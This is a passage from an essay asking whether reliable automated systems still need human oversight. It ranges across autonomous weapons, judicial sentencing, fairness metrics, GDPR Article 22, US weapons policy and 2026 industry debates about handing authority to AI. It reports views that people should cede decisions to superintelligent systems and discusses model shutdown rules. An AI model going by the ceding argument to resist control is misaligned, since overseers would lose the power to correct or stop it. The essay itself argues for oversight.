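Keeping a person in place just to have someone to blame would also be unfair to that person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The responsibility argument is a good reason to name an accountable person or organisation before anyone deploys a system, but little reason to have a person review every decision.

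### Dignity in decisions to kill

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that machines should never decide to kill. In his view, killing is lawful and moral only if somebody with some grasp of what a human life is worth has judged it justified in the circumstances. A machine can check whether a person matches a description but cannot make that judgement, so anyone it kills dies arbitrarily, even if a careful soldier would have chosen the same target.

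A critic can reply that this argument would also condemn much of ordinary war. An artillery crew firing at a map reference does not consider the people there one by one, and a heat-seeking missile homes in on heat after launch without any such consideration. If these killings can be permissible, individual consideration isn't necessary, and if they can't, autonomy is not what makes them wrong. Asaro's defenders can answer that somebody judged the target before the crew fired, but a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a particular area at a particular time has made a similar judgement.

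The dignity argument is harder to defend for civilians who die by mistake. In the thought experiment, human soldiers kill 100 such civilians and the machine kills 10. I find it hard to believe that respect for the other 90 requires letting soldiers kill them.

Error counts do not capture mercy, however. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire, because the man seemed to him a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist". The laws of war permitted the shot, so a specification based on them would count neither firing nor holding fire as an error. A machine could therefore meet its specification perfectly and still kill many people whom soldiers would have spared. How much this matters depends on how often soldiers show mercy and how often they are cruel,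 and the evidence on soldiers' conduct in Arkin's survey is discouraging.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) first argue that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, which would make a complete specification of it impossible. They then ask whether anything would be wrong with a weapon that made the right choice every time. Their answer goes roughly as follows:

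1. A decision to kill is morally deficient if whoever makes it does not act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires attitudes such as belief or desire, which machines lack.
3. So a machine's decisions to kill are deficient in at least one respect, even if it always picks the right targets.

To support the first premise, they imagine a racist who enlists because he wants to kill members of a certain ethnic group. His country happens to be fighting a just war against them, and he kills only legitimate targets. Most of us would still be uneasy about sending him to fight.

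But that unease may come from judging his character, or from expecting him to do something terrible as soon as nobody is watching. A machine proved correct has no hatred and poses no such risk. The commander who sends it may also have good reasons, just like one who launches a missile. The second premise is about machines as Purves and colleagues understood them, so it would need a new defence if an AI system had beliefs and desires of its own.

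Even if both premises are true, something "deficient in at least one respect" may still be better in others. A surgeon who operates only for money may act for a poor reason, but a sensible patient would still choose that surgeon over a kind one who loses ten times as many patients.

### A right to a human decision

Courts and public offices raise a different issue, because the person affected is present and may want to be heard. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq examines four possible grounds for such a right. One is accuracy, which the thought experiment removes. The others are the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the demand that the state reason properly about each person instead of acting on a category, and harm to people outside the case.

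Huq finds that none of these supports a general right. Human officials often give no real reasons and routinely sort people into categories. Some machines could accept more information from the person than a busy clerk would. Huq instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Calibration here means roughly that if a tool gives a group of people a 30 per cent risk of missing a court date, about 30 per cent of them miss it.

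In a 2019 article, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defended human judges for a reason that does not depend on the quality of their decisions. They argued that people in a democracy should be judged by someone who could in principle be in their position. A judge who sends someone to prison lives under the same criminal law and could go to prison too, but a machine could not.

This explains why a flawless sentence from a machine might still seem like an imposition. In practice, though, a judge may be very unlikely to end up in the defendant's position. A well-paid judge, for example, will probably never be charged with sleeping rough. An innocent defendant would also have good reason to prefer an accurate machine to a fallible human equal, because in the thought experiment the human judge wrongly convicts more innocent people.

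Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban (2021) emphasise the right to contest a decision. The hypothetical reliable machine could hear many appeals more accurately than a person. But suppose a woman loses a benefit because she turned down a job to care for her disabled father. If the rule makes no exception for carers, the machine has applied it correctly. Her complaint is that the rule is unjust, and a proof that the machine follows the rule does not address that complaint. She needs access to somebody with the authority to change the rule.

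### Who decides what counts as correct

One premise of the thought experiment was that the specification is "the one people want". For a prison sentence, most of the difficulty is in choosing that specification. No measurement can establish whether a burglary deserves two years or three, because the answer depends on how much weight to give punishment, deterrence and reform.

Even a seemingly technical standard can involve such a choice. Suppose a tool predicts who will reoffend. In each of two groups, it flags 75 per cent of the people who will reoffend, and 75 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group, 500 of every 1,000 people reoffend. The tool flags 500 people, including 125 of the 500 who would not reoffend, or 25 per cent. In the second group, 200 of every 1,000 people reoffend. The tool flags 200 people, including 50 of the 800 who would not reoffend, or about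 6 per cent. Someone who would not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group as in the second.

Alexandra Chouldechova, who also worked on the Allegheny County study, showed in 2017 that this is unavoidable. If p is the share of a group who reoffend, c the share of future offenders that the tool catches, and v the share of flagged people who reoffend, then:

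rate of false flags = c × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

If a share p of a group would reoffend and the tool catches a share c of them, it correctly flags cp of the group. These correct flags are a share v of all its flags, so it wrongly flags cp(1 − v)/v of the group. Dividing that by 1 − p gives the rate of false flags among people who would not reoffend. If p differs between two groups, then c, v and the rate of false flags cannot all be equal across them unless the tool never raises a false flag or never catches anyone. Better predictions shrink the gap between the groups, but someone still has to decide which kind of equality matters most.

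An expert, human or artificial, might choose more wisely than voters would. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to rule, and he calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". For example, a doctor who is right about your diet has no authority to control what you eat.

This argument doesn't require a person in every decision, because people can exercise their authority in advance. For example, a parliament sets the tax rates and lets software calculate each bill. But people have little authority over a rule if they can't find out how the machine applies it or change it once it is in use. Human judges also alert legislators to unfairness in a rule that they didn't know about, as in a case like the carer's, and that information could be lost if no human saw the cases. So democratic authority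 supports human oversight of a reliable system, mainly as the power to inspect, revise and stop it.

### A brake, a cancer screen, a prison sentence and a lethal strike

The arguments have very different force in different settings, even for equally reliable machines.

| Decision | What people would lose without a human decision-maker | Oversight they would still be owed |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Almost nothing | A regulator who can order changes |
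| Reading a cancer screen | Little, if a doctor still discusses the result | A say in how many false alarms to accept for each cancer found |
| A prison sentence | Judgement by someone who lives under the same law | Reasons, a hearing, and an appeal to someone who can change the result |
| A lethal strike | Consideration of the individual, and possible mercy | A commander who decides whether to use force there, and answers for it |

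Removing human oversight from automatic braking is easy to defend because almost everyone agrees on the aim, and nobody wants to contest the decision in the half-second before a collision. A driver's objection to having no way to switch the brake off is weak if the brake also protects pedestrians. Removing the person who reads cancer screening images is nearly as easy to defend. Patients are owed an explanation and a choice of treatment, and a doctor can provide both without having read the image. How to trade off missed cancers against false alarms is still a value judgement, but a health service can make it once for everyone.

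The case for a human decision-maker is strongest for prison sentences. A prison sentence expresses a community's condemnation as well as imposing hardship, and it is doubtful that a machine can condemn anyone on a community's behalf. The person sentenced can also speak, hear reasons and appeal. Even so, if machines made far fewer wrongful convictions than humans, I would let a machine decide whether the evidence proves guilt. A human could still decide the punishment.

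The target of a lethal strike cannot appeal afterwards, so any human judgement has to come first. The case for having a person decide whether to use force in a given place and time seems strong to me, but the case for having a person approve each shot seems much weaker if that person would kill more civilians than the machine would. However, the assumption that the system is reliable is least realistic here, because an enemy will try to make the machine fail and nobody has an exact definition of a civilian that a verifier could use.

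### Whether the two senses of "required" separate

Writing a demand for reasons, appeal or accountability into a specification turns an ethical requirement into a technical one. If the specification states that "a judge who has heard the defendant must choose the sentence", no machine working alone can meet it, however accurate it is. The requirement is then part of P in M ⊨ P, and a verifier would report a failure if it were not met.

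The two senses still differ in what would make the human unnecessary. A better machine might need no help to meet a requirement that the defendant receive the true reasons within ten days, and the functional need for a person would then end. But no improvement in the machine's performance would satisfy a requirement that a person whom voters can remove answer for the sentence.

Some reasons for human oversight are hard to classify. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people are more willing to obey the law when they think the authorities treat them fairly, even when they lose. If defendants felt that a machine had not listened to them, they might reoffend more. A human judge would then reduce crime, which is a functional benefit, but only because people believe they are owed a human hearing. That benefit could disappear if a later generation trusted machines more than judges.

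A requirement for human oversight can fail both to catch errors and to give people a real hearing, as when a clerk approves a thousand decisions a day without reading them.

### Article 22 and Directive 3000.09

Some legal requirements for human involvement do not depend directly on a system's error rate. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

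That wording makes no exception for accurate systems. When the European Commission proposed an earlier version of the rule in 1990, it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions about themselves. By 1992 it was also warning that officials might give too much weight to a computer's seemingly objective answer and neglect their own responsibility. The first concern would still apply to a perfect system, but the second is mostly about automation bias.

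Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might avoid it by adding a person who merely confirms the machine's answer. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapons, requires designs that leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service, a person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon but does not have to approve each target, so the weapon can then select and attack targets alone. The government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning differs between weapons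 and situations.

The directive protects the commander's control but gives the target no rights. It requires weapons to work in realistic conditions, stay within the intended time and area, and stop or ask an operator if they cannot. Most of these requirements concern how the weapon performs, although a commander's judgement also makes somebody answerable under the laws of war. Senior officials must approve covered weapons before development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised as a significant loophole. A recent law requires that Congress be told of any waiver.

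The 2023 wording may not last, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* of June 5, 2026 ordered an update by September 3 and a review every year after that. Anyone relying on the 2023 text may need to check whether a new version has replaced it. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary that a rapid update could be risky if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

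A Senate committee has approved its own rules, Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. The bill would write into law a requirement for human judgement and some of the directive's testing rules, but it does not specify what that judgement would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the provisions, said "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm".

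Gillibrand's reason would apply even to a perfect weapon. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a different reason earlier in 2026, when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. He said that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Because his objection concerns how well the systems work, a sufficiently good proof or track record would answer it.

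### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever give up such decisions. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They argue, much like those who favor removing the human, that if AI proves better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, insisting on human control would be irrational and perhaps wrong. Supporters cite self-driving cars as an example.

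Mills also cited Amodei's past remarks that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but would also want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, for Newsweek, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

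Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will to AI, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Axios stood by its report. Amodei opposes letting AI govern society, but distinguishes this from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, 2026). He thinks more autonomy is clearly desirable in many such cases, but would consider slowing or stopping it where it causes severe job losses or lets AI develop more powerful AI without enough human supervision.

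His distinction fits the argument from democratic authority. Voters would lose their say over the law if a machine decided what it should be, but not if a machine braked a car. The distinction works less well for the hard cases, because imposing a prison sentence or launching a lethal strike is both a single task and an exercise of state power. A government could also hand over its work one task at a time. If machines assessed every tax bill, benefit claim and parole application, officials might no longer understand the system well enough to change it, even though nobody had voted to let AI govern. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, similarly fears that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

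Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases such as "human control and agency" without changing what they build. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed.

Microsoft had published a more specific commitment two months earlier. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) describes a draft code for the company's own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it is evidence of what the company intends, not of how its models behave.

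This ranking makes sense on functional grounds while nobody can prove that a model is reliable, because a wrongly abandoned task usually does less harm than a model that nobody can stop. With the imaginary machine, the ranking would sometimes cause the harm that the case for removing the human warns about, for instance if someone shut down a system that was about to prevent a collision. People could still have reason to accept that harm to keep their authority over the machine. But a rule that a model must obey a human does not make that human answerable to anyone. If the person who can stop or redirect the model works for the company that sells it, the public gains a say only if courts, regulators or voters can overrule that company.
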